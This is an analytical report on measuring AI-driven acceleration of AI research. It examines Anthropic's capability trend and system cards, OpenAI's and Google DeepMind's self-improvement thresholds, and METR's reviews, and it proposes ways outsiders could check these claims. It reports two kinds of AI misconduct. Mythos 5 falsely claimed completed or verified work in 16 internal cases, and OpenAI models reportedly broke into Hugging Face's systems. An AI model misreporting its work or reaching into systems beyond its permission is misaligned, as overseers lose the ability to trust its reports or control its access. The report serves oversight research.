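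In the September card, Anthropic reports a newer test called CoBench, which gives a model the code, logs and messages from a past moment in the company's history. The model must find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the known cause. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model cannot replace them. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, possibly because it investigates more briefly. CoBench is closer to the company's real work than the older tasks, but it tests whether a model can replace staff, and a model that scores far below 85% could still save engineers a lot of time.

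### The evidence behind closed doors

Anthropic still relied mainly on its daily experience with the models to deny that it had met the threshold, and in June it supported this with better data than in April. It used Claude to search 886 internal uses of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, and published counts for several types of mistake. In 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it claimed to have finished or checked work when it had not. In one of those 16, it told a user that a reporting tool was "verified end-to-end", but the tool failed as soon as the user ran it. These counts give a rough idea of how often such errors occur, though Claude may have missed some. In September, Anthropic described similar weaknesses as more modest than in some earlier models, without quoting examples or publishing counts.

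Anthropic also judges the pace of research by internal measures that combine estimates of staff productivity with data on their AI use and output. It withholds most of these measures, citing competitive reasons, and refers readers to its June essay for the part it has published. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, saw only a little additional information from the company. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the published figures include a test in which Claude made code 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for skilled people. That test measures skill at one task, and the other published figures concern amounts of code or staff opinions, so none of them measures the pace of AI progress.

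Without the data, readers have only Anthropic's descriptions to follow from card to card:

| Card | Index score | Trend | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 161.29 | old line shifted up | "well short" of a doubling |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 | no further bend, but not conclusive | "short" of a doubling |
| Mythos 5.1, September | 161.98 | one-time event | no clear dramatic acceleration, but recent changes hard to detect |

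The word "well" disappeared in July. That could be a stylistic edit, but the August Risk Report points the same way. According to the September card, Anthropic had become less confident that the risk was low, partly because its tasks had saturated and partly because it saw "early signs of potential acceleration". So the company became more certain that the April jump was over while it began to worry about its internal indicators. Both can be true because the index describes finished models, while the internal indicators may respond sooner to changes in the work. But outsiders could not see the internal evidence, which became less reassuring as the public evidence became more so.

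Anthropic could make the internal measures checkable without revealing research secrets. It could commit to a set of indicators in advance, have a reviewer calculate them at regular intervals, and publish each one relative to its value in early 2026. The reviewer could also report what share of the indicators had risen and whether the company had changed any definitions.

### Drastically faster, but not twice as fast

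In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI building AI had made progress drastically faster. In the Mythos 5.1 card, published the same month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI and a capability trend with the same slope as before Mythos Preview. Whether both can be true depends on what Amodei was comparing the pace with.

A drastic speed-up from AI is consistent with a straight trend line if the speed-up is measured against a world without AI assistance. Anthropic writes in the card that internal use of recent models was "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". Suppose the index rises 14 points a year and would have risen only 8 without AI, because the easier ideas had run out. AI then makes progress 1.75 times as fast, which a chief executive might fairly call drastic, yet the trend line stays straight. On this reading, the multiplier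 would have to be below 2, given the judgment in the August Risk Report, relayed by Benzinga, that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

If Amodei meant that progress had become drastically faster than in earlier years, there is little support for that in the index. It has risen about 12 points a year since April, slightly slower than the old pace, and Anthropic credits the fast jump before that to people. He could still be right about unreleased models or the most recent months, since Anthropic concedes that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

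Amodei presumably has access to the measures that Anthropic redacts, so his opinion carries some weight. But "drastically" has no agreed size, so no score could contradict him. Others could test his statement if it included a multiplier, a baseline and a period. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but this did not settle the matter because the declaration rested on a forecast.

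## A constructed example: the same trend with and without AI research

Anthropic uses a steady capability trend as a "rule-out measure" for AI-driven acceleration. Whether this measure works depends on what contributes to the trend, and a few invented companies are enough to test it.

### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues divide a model's capability score into two parts:

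C = k log F + b

F is the compute used to train the model, and k sets how much extra compute raises capability. The remaining term, b, is called algorithmic quality and covers whatever makes one model better than another trained with the same compute. Because of the logarithm, multiplying compute by ten always adds the same amount to the score.

New methods and larger training runs usually arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. To estimate k, the researchers compared models built with the same recipe at different sizes. They found enough data for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 points on Epoch AI's public scale. After subtracting compute's contribution from the scores of frontier models, they found that b rose by 0.297 units a year, just over half of the frontier's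 total annual gain of 0.55 units. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year, since exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The other 0.25 units imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. This agrees with a separate estimate of four- to fivefold, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The agreement doesn't confirm the split, however. Since b is whatever remains after subtracting compute's part, a different k would have passed the same check. The three model families give noticeably different answers:

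| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 73% |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. The central estimate, that algorithms account for about half of all progress, is very imprecise. With statistical error included, their range for the gain from algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or roughly a fifth to nine-tenths of all progress.

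A remainder also combines many effects. Better training data raises b, and so does a good idea, whether it came from a person or a model. The researchers left out distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, because F does not include the compute used to produce those outputs. Applying the split to Claude models would raise a similar problem, since Anthropic trains them partly on synthetic data from other models.

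### Four invented histories

Imagine a company whose index normally rises 14 points a year, half from compute and half from algorithms. On Epoch AI's scale, 0.297 units is about 7 points, so this is close to the central estimate. The four histories below are inventions and describe no real developer:

| History | Compute adds | Human research alone adds | AI multiplies research by | Index rises |
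|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no help from AI | 7 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| B: harder ideas, helpful AI | 7 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 14 |
| C: much more compute | 14 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| D: AI doubles the pace | 7 | 7 | 3 | 28 |

Companies A and B have the same index scores, which rise 7 points a year, but only B uses AI in its research. In B, the easier ideas have run out, so people working without AI would add only 4.7 points a year. AI makes their research 1.5 times as productive, which brings the gain back to 7. An outsider who saw only the scores could not tell which company uses AI in its research.

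Whether this refutes Anthropic's premise depends on what "AI-driven acceleration" means. If it means AI's own contribution to the pace, which is what Anthropic wants to detect, that contribution is 2.3 points a year in B, and the straight line is no evidence against it. If it means a rise in the pace over time, B contains none and the premise holds almost by definition.

History C has a clear bend, with a slope ratio of 1.5, without any help from AI. The compute growth behind that bend would be hard to sustain for long. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so doubling compute's yearly contribution means squaring its yearly growth, from about 4.5-fold to 20-fold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year. Spending on training runs would then have to grow more than thirteenfold in a year instead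 of threefold.

For a single model, though, a company can raise training compute without buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went to experiments. Moving chips from experiments to one large run could produce a jump followed by the old slope, which is also the shape of Anthropic's trend since April. If one point on Anthropic's index equals about one point on Epoch AI's, training Claude Mythos Preview with four times as much compute as the trend predicts would explain its whole 5.8-point lead. Across the three estimates of k, the compute needed ranges from about three to eight times the trend's prediction.

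In history D, AI doubles the pace. As compute still adds only 7 points, algorithms have to supply the other 21, three times as much as before. If algorithms normally supply a share s of progress, the multiple needed is 1 + 1/s:

- 3, if the share is one half
- between 2.4 and 3.1, for the shares in the table of LLaMA models
- between 2.1 and 6.5, over the full range that Ho and colleagues give

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and no extra compute for experiments, staff would need an uplift of about 7.4 to triple the speed of algorithmic research. The 1.5-fold gain in history B requires an uplift of only 2.1, less than Anthropic's staff reported even in February.

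### How large an effect could stay hidden

Anthropic's premise is much stronger for ruling out large effects than small ones. Suppose AI tripled the pace of algorithmic research within a year, while harder problems cut what people could contribute alone by a fifth, to 5.6 points. The index would rise 23.8 points that year instead of 14. The excess of almost 10 points is larger than Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend, which Anthropic noticed. The trend would stay straight only if research difficulty rose almost exactly as fast as AI's help, and kept doing so as the models improved.

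There is also a ceiling. While compute goes on adding 7 of the 14 points, taking AI away could never cut the pace below 7, so AI cannot have more than doubled it. The table shows what a steady 14 points a year would require for different amounts of help:

| AI multiplies algorithmic research by | Human research alone would add | Index would rise without AI | AI's effect on the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
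| 1.5 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 1.33 times |
| 3 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 1.5 times |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.75 times |

A 1.75-fold effect, as in the earlier example of a drastic speed-up, could stay hidden only if people had become seven times less productive on their own, which is hard to believe over a year or two. However, the largest effect that could stay hidden depends on how much of the progress comes from algorithms. If they supply nine-tenths of it, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the hidden effect could in principle be elevenfold.

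An exact offset is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because steady progress has relied on something similar for years. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Yet the public index has risen at a constant pace since late 2024, presumably because the problems got harder as research effort grew.

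AI could contribute to this process without changing the trend line if it did work for which a company would otherwise have hired people. Suppose research effort has to grow threefold a year to keep algorithmic progress constant, and that the pace of research is proportional to effort, as Greenblatt assumes. In history B, the company's staff and experimental compute only double, which gives it two-thirds of the effort it needs, so people alone add 4.7 points instead of 7. The company would reach the third row of the table within a year only if its staff and experimental compute stopped growing altogether, which does not fit a company expanding as fast as Anthropic. Offsetting slower growth in this way could therefore plausibly, on its own, hide an AI effect of about 1.2 times on the overall pace after one year, or about 1.4 times after two years if the shortfall recurred.

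Measurement error could hide more of AI's contribution. If AI multiplied research by 1.5 and ideas did not get any harder, the index would rise 17.5 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.25. Given how uncertain Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 change was, a company with fewer frontier models could easily mistake that rise for a straight line. If ideas did get harder and measurement error hid the remaining change in slope, the true rise could be 17.5 points a year when people alone would have managed 11.7. AI would then be making progress 1.5 times as fast, and no one could tell from the scores.

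A doubling is easier to detect. If AI doubled a base pace of 11.7 points a year, the index would rise 23.3 points a year, or 1.67 times the old slope. Noise might hide this increase for some months, as it hid the first gains after April, but probably not for two years. On these assumptions, a long straight trend is good evidence that AI has not doubled a company's pace, but poor evidence against an increase of a fifth or even a half.

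Some effects would be delayed. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. A method that an AI agent discovers today may bring most of its benefit only in a much larger training run, and that benefit would not show up in the index until the company had the chips for the run. It would also be harder to separate the 7 points from compute from the 7 from algorithms, because each part would depend on the other.

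### A straight line at the edge of self-sustaining progress

A capability trend can also be a straight line when the feedback loop is strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the pace of progress as the product of three factors: the baseline productivity of research, which more staff or compute would raise; a factor that falls as research gets harder; and a factor that rises as AI becomes more capable and helps more. He defines a reproduction number, R, as the strength of AI's feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement in AI leads to larger ones later if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

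When R is exactly 1, the feedback and the growing difficulty cancel, and Burtsev's equation implies that progress continues at a constant pace if the baseline stays constant. So a company that kept a straight trend without adding staff or chips would be at the boundary of self-amplifying improvement. If its staff and chips were growing quickly, the same trend would imply an R below 1, because the extra resources would be making up the difference. The scores would be identical in both cases, and only the growth in resources would distinguish them.

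Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In one of his simulations, AI's help brings a capability milestone forward from 24 years to about 21, even though R stays below 1 throughout. Nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback or of the growing difficulty, so he chose illustrative values for both. The model therefore shows which situations could look alike, but it is not evidence that Anthropic is near the boundary.

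### "Twice as fast" depends on the scale

The histories so far assume that a point on the index always means the same amount of progress. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect a slope ratio, but a nonlinear change to the scale does. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a unit of capability is a fixed change in the logarithm of the odds of success on a given benchmark. That is a sensible choice, but other measures of progress are nonlinear functions of it.

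METR's time horizons are one example. Ho and colleagues convert their score into a time horizon with the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 14 points a year, or about 0.58 units, the time horizon grows about 8.6-fold a year. If a model can manage one-hour tasks, its successor a year later would manage tasks of about 8.6 hours, and the model a year after that would manage tasks of about 74 hours. The horizon grows by about 7.6 hours in the first year and 65 in the second, so progress measured in hours becomes almost nine times as fast even though the index rises at a constant rate.

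Anthropic's policy avoids some of this ambiguity by explaining a doubling in terms of effective compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as k times the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubled slope on the index matches the policy's doubling as long as k stays constant, but they warn that it may not. If tenfold more effective compute began to add 12 points instead of 9, the index would rise a third faster even though research was proceeding as before. A falling k could similarly hide a real acceleration. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

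A developer could leave less room for argument by stating which scale it will use before it sees the results, and by also reporting the slope ratio for the logarithm of the time horizon. If the two ratios agreed, a bend, or the lack of one, would be less likely to come from how the index is built.

### Models that stay inside the company

An index can include only models that someone has tested, and a public index includes only those whose results are public. Mythos Preview was used internally for six weeks before its announcement, and at the old pace the index would rise less than 2 points in that time. A constant delay moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope.

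A changing delay does alter the slope. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 28 points a year, twice the normal pace, but over the year the company lengthens the wait between first internal use and release by six months. Outsiders would still see the frontier rise by 14 points. If a company's internal models kept improving by 14 points a year but it shortened the wait from six months to two over the year, outsiders would see a rise of almost 19 points.

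This matters more for recursive self-improvement than for most uses of a capability index, because a model can speed up research as soon as the company's own staff have it. A company may also be slowest to release this kind of model, either for safety or to keep an advantage over competitors. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is an example of a gap between internal and released models. A company could fix this by publishing a score and a date of first internal use for every model that would have set a record, whether or not it was released. Even if the company used code names for the models, an outside reviewer could confirm that the list was complete.

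### Data that would tell the histories apart

History C is the easiest to identify. Anyone who knew each frontier model's training compute could subtract compute's contribution and see that algorithms were still adding 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues note that figures on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so outsiders cannot do this reliably for the models that matter most. Total spending on chips is a poor substitute because a company can shift chips between experiments and training.

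Telling A from B takes information about research effort:

| Yearly figure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index | 14 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Growth in training compute | 4.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |
| Growth in research staff and experimental compute | threefold | twofold | threefold |
| Gain from algorithms | 7 points | 7 points | 7 points |

Company B makes the same algorithmic progress as Company A with less human effort and fewer experiments. The headcount must count only research staff, since a company can triple its total staff by hiring salespeople. Spending figures would capture inputs that headcount misses, such as contractors, purchased training data, and the compute that runs AI agents for the company's own researchers. Spending on that compute would rise steeply in B and stay near zero in A. Companies can publish such figures without revealing their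 methods. For example, Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures would narrow the possibilities but would not prove history B. The same algorithmic gain from less effort could also mean that the company had hired better researchers or come across an unusually productive idea. A reviewer would still need a direct comparison, such as a randomised trial.

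In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies monitor the automation of their own research in a standard format. They expect outsiders who rely on indirect signals to be far less reliable. Language models largely drafted the report, and people reviewed it. No measurements support this judgment about outsiders, but histories A and B support it in one respect. The two companies' scores will remain the same however many benchmarks an outsider adds to the index, while a few yearly figures on staff, compute and spending would at least show that the companies differ.

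## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: thresholds and measures other than the trend

OpenAI, the Anthropic competitor that makes ChatGPT, judges self-improvement mainly by what a model can do rather than by a capability index. Since September 2026 it has also published figures on how its researchers use AI. Some of these figures cover compute and research effort, the kind of data that could distinguish two companies with identical capability trends.

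### Thresholds below and above a doubling

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2 (April 2025) has an AI self-improvement category with two levels. A model reaches the High level if its impact, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

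A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. For example, an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take only four weeks.

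Greenblatt's formula for turning staff productivity into progress gives a rough idea of how these levels compare with Anthropic's doubling. An extra engineer for every researcher at most doubles the available labour, so High corresponds to an uplift of 2 or less:

| Threshold | Staff uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | up to 2 | up to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, acceleration route | 5.3 | 2 |
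| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | 34 | 5 |

The formula is uncertain and the companies use different baselines, but the order is clear. OpenAI could triple its pace and still truthfully report that it had not met the lagging indicator. The indicator is also slow, because OpenAI must confirm that a faster pace has lasted. If that took three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would already have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

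The higher bar makes the lagging indicator easier to check with a trend line. At the pace Epoch AI measured after April 2024, the frontier of its public index gains about 4 points in three months. At five times that pace, it would gain 19 points, most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An error of 5 points either way, like the one in Anthropic's June comparison, could hide a doubling of the pace over three months but not a fivefold rise. Epoch AI's frontier rose about 15 points a year up to June 2026. This is good evidence that no company had released models that improved at anything like the Critical pace, though OpenAI's unreleased models could have improved faster.

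Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, also combined pace and automation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. One level covered models that had sped up AI development, or could speed it up, to a pace substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. The other covered models that could fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and automating every team is a much higher bar. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework. The 2025 version had the same difficulty as Anthropic's policy, because checking the level for pace required a baseline and a judgment about how much of any speedup AI had caused.

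### Who tests, and who decides

OpenAI checks whether a model has reached one of its thresholds in two stages. It first runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, then may order what it calls a deep dive, such as expert testing or an outside evaluation. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

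A capability test can show early that a model has a dangerous skill, whereas a trend line shows the effect only after people have used the skill for months. But OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound, because better tools or instructions might get more out of the same model, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic's models passed nearly all of its research tasks, and the company found that even this didn't prove that research had sped up.

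The leading indicator has a more basic problem. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique of the framework, points out that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist differs from current models that beat people at narrow tasks. The objection is fair because, without a stated criterion, no test result could contradict OpenAI if it denied having such an agent.

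The critique also reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Three outside bodies tested the model's cyber skills and two tested its biological skills. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The critique proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If OpenAI defined the leading indicator, they could judge it with access to the model alone. To judge the High threshold, which concerns the effect on OpenAI's own researchers, they would also need access to the staff and their records.

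OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a list of the most important safety findings for the company's strongest released model. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and the list does not mention self-improvement. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those statements make sense only if OpenAI believed it had not reached Critical for self-improvement.

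A finding of High self-improvement capability would have had little practical effect. The only safeguard that version 2 attaches to it is a security standard that High cyber capability already requires, and Astra had passed the High threshold for cyber capability. But the public would have learned that OpenAI thought AI had become as useful as a second workforce of engineers.

The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Astra card still used the definition of Critical cyber capability from version 2 of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to release, which the same internal group and board committee may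 review and oversee. OpenAI could use the rewrite to define the superhuman researcher and state which public or reviewable measurements count towards a fivefold pace.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Setting a date in advance is good practice, but it tests a company only if the goal is precise. OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, a cost or a limit on how much direction the system may need.

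Records of real work provide the most informative evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours.

More than half of the successes involved help, so on average over those months, agents must have completed unaided fewer than half of the 4–8 hour tasks with a known outcome. OpenAI does not state this, but it follows however high the overall success rate was. For example, if agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks and had help with 55% of those successes, they completed only 36% of the tasks unaided.

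The result is consistent with the announcement, since an intern works under direction, but it shows how modest the claim is compared with full automation. The upper end of the definition is also poorly supported, because the definition extends to tasks of a few days, while OpenAI gives figures for interventions only on tasks of up to one working day. An average over six months may also hide a rapid improvement towards the end. OpenAI could settle both points by reporting the share of tasks that agents completed without help, broken down by month and task length.

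Even those figures would depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. They learn what an agent is good at, so its success rate can rise even if the model hasn't improved. They may also start giving it harder work, which would hide an improvement. The classifier could also make mistakes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. METR or another evaluator could check a random sample of the sessions against the finished work.

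### More agents, more experiments

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

As eWeek correctly notes, the ratio reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't mean that the workforce has in effect quadrupled. Running time is an especially awkward measure because a better agent may finish sooner. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 even though research had become easier.

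Spending has a similar weakness. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. The gap suggests that the benefit is uneven too, but the figures don't show whether heavy users get more research done or just launch more agents.

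Cunningham and colleagues quote the July statement that coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, which implies that the share started at 1% or less. Growth from such a low base is evidence that OpenAI changed how it works, but it is weak evidence about the pace of progress, and it can't continue for long. The share itself would be more useful than its growth. If agents now take 5% of research compute, nearly all of it is left for experiments, but at 50% they would compete for compute with the experiments they are meant to speed up.

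The other figures are closer to research output, but each could improve for reasons other than faster research:

| OpenAI's finding | Another possible reason | Result that would count against faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter in August | More available compute | No increase among teams whose compute stayed the same |
| Higher success rates on delegated tasks | Staff choose tasks better | No increase when new models repeat January's tasks |
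| Fewer requests for help in a main support channel | Staff turn to agents even when these do not solve the problem | No fall in the time that faults cost each project |
| More agent work in every phase of research | Agents write more text for the same work | No increase in finished projects |

OpenAI acknowledges the growth in compute but warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these figures. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Its data suggest that these tasks include high-level planning, which made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by phase of research. OpenAI also writes that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Like Anthropic's daily experience with its models, this is reasonable evidence against full automation but much weaker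 evidence against acceleration.

Outsiders could not reproduce any of these figures, because they all come from internal logs. But a reviewer with access to the logs could quickly recalculate most of them, and wishful thinking is less likely to distort measurements of running time and compute than a staff survey. The figures would mainly be useful for estimating how much research effort AI adds. The capability trend could then show whether that effort, along with growth in staff and compute, produced more progress.

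The August events at OpenAI illustrate another limit of model-by-model rules. OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. If a self-improvement threshold restricted only the model that reached it, the company's overall pace of research might similarly stay almost unchanged.

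### A loss curve that bent in 2026

In November, OpenAI published a trend of its own in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text before any further training. His measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0.

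OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a score converts into a typical probability for the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
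| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | new abilities expected, but unknown |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in OpenAI's post that closely resembles Anthropic's position in April. The loss curve accelerated steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

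OpenAI thus concedes that AI caused some acceleration, but "only partly" could cover a large effect. Suppose the curve became four times as steep and automation caused a third of the increase. Automation would then have added as much progress each year as OpenAI had previously made in a year from all causes. To make the attribution checkable, OpenAI would have to state how much the curve steepened and the estimated share for each cause. It could estimate compute's share from the usual relationship between training compute and loss, then have a reviewer trace where the main design changes came from.

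The loss curve has advantages over a capability index as a measurement. Every model is scored on the same test, so scores don't shift when someone adds a benchmark, and a large body of text leaves little random error. Only a reviewer with access to the saved models could repeat the whole series. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that third parties cannot verify the values because they depend on OpenAI's internal code.

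According to InfoCom, Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation matters because reasoning models are the usual explanation for the 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index, so a loss curve might have shown little of it. Comparison is hard partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove that problem, but a company that trained on more code would still have an advantage if the shared text were code.

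The scale is also hard to interpret. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was only 0.08, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. If the curve becomes twice as steep, capabilities aren't necessarily improving twice as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several measures, which seems about right. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers it to raw compute as a basis for limits, because much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

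Efficiency is also the main gap in OpenAI's data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that each developer reports different statistics, with no assurance that these are the ones that matter. He models AI research as a set of tasks and separates capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much compute as before for each, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more work. If it becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the work that still needs humans limits the pace of research. In his model, progress sustains itself only if the returns to research effort exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency.

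His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency barely exceeds the threshold, so it is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

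The research-intern data mostly concern capability, and the agent-workdays measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, not what each unit of compute produces. OpenAI could measure both of Tadepalli's quantities by running each new model on a fixed set of real research tasks from January and publishing the share completed without help and the compute used per success. An outside reviewer could hold the tasks and repeat the runs. If compute per success stopped falling, or the unaided share stayed flat while agent use kept rising, that would be evidence against OpenAI's impression that its tools are meaningfully accelerating research.

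## METR's reviews of Anthropic: what outsiders could check

Most people outside a developer have only its system card to go on. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he basically agreed with the judgments in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, but found the published evidence for them weak. He thought the model was very likely below the automated-research threshold, but would have been much less sure from the card alone. He also relied on METR's time horizons, an assumption that the model was not a big scale-up from earlier ones, and guesses about how Anthropic had run its tests and staff survey.

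The survey mattered because the model had passed most of the automated tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, the model fell short of the threshold if most respondents thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most put their productivity uplift below threefold. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. He also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions and to survey people who had used the model for more than a week or two.

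His objection to the rule concerns Anthropic's reasoning, which anyone can check by reading the card. But his requests concern the data, and a reader cannot tell from a summary whether the staff understood the question or whether Anthropic counted their answers correctly.

### The review of the February Risk Report

METR could check more than a reader of the card could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

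METR used Anthropic's public documents, its own time horizons, and its general impressions of the model. Anthropic also gave METR a private supplement with an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with staff, and some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0 to 49%. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use their answers to help rule the threshold in or out, and one table had questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to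 see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

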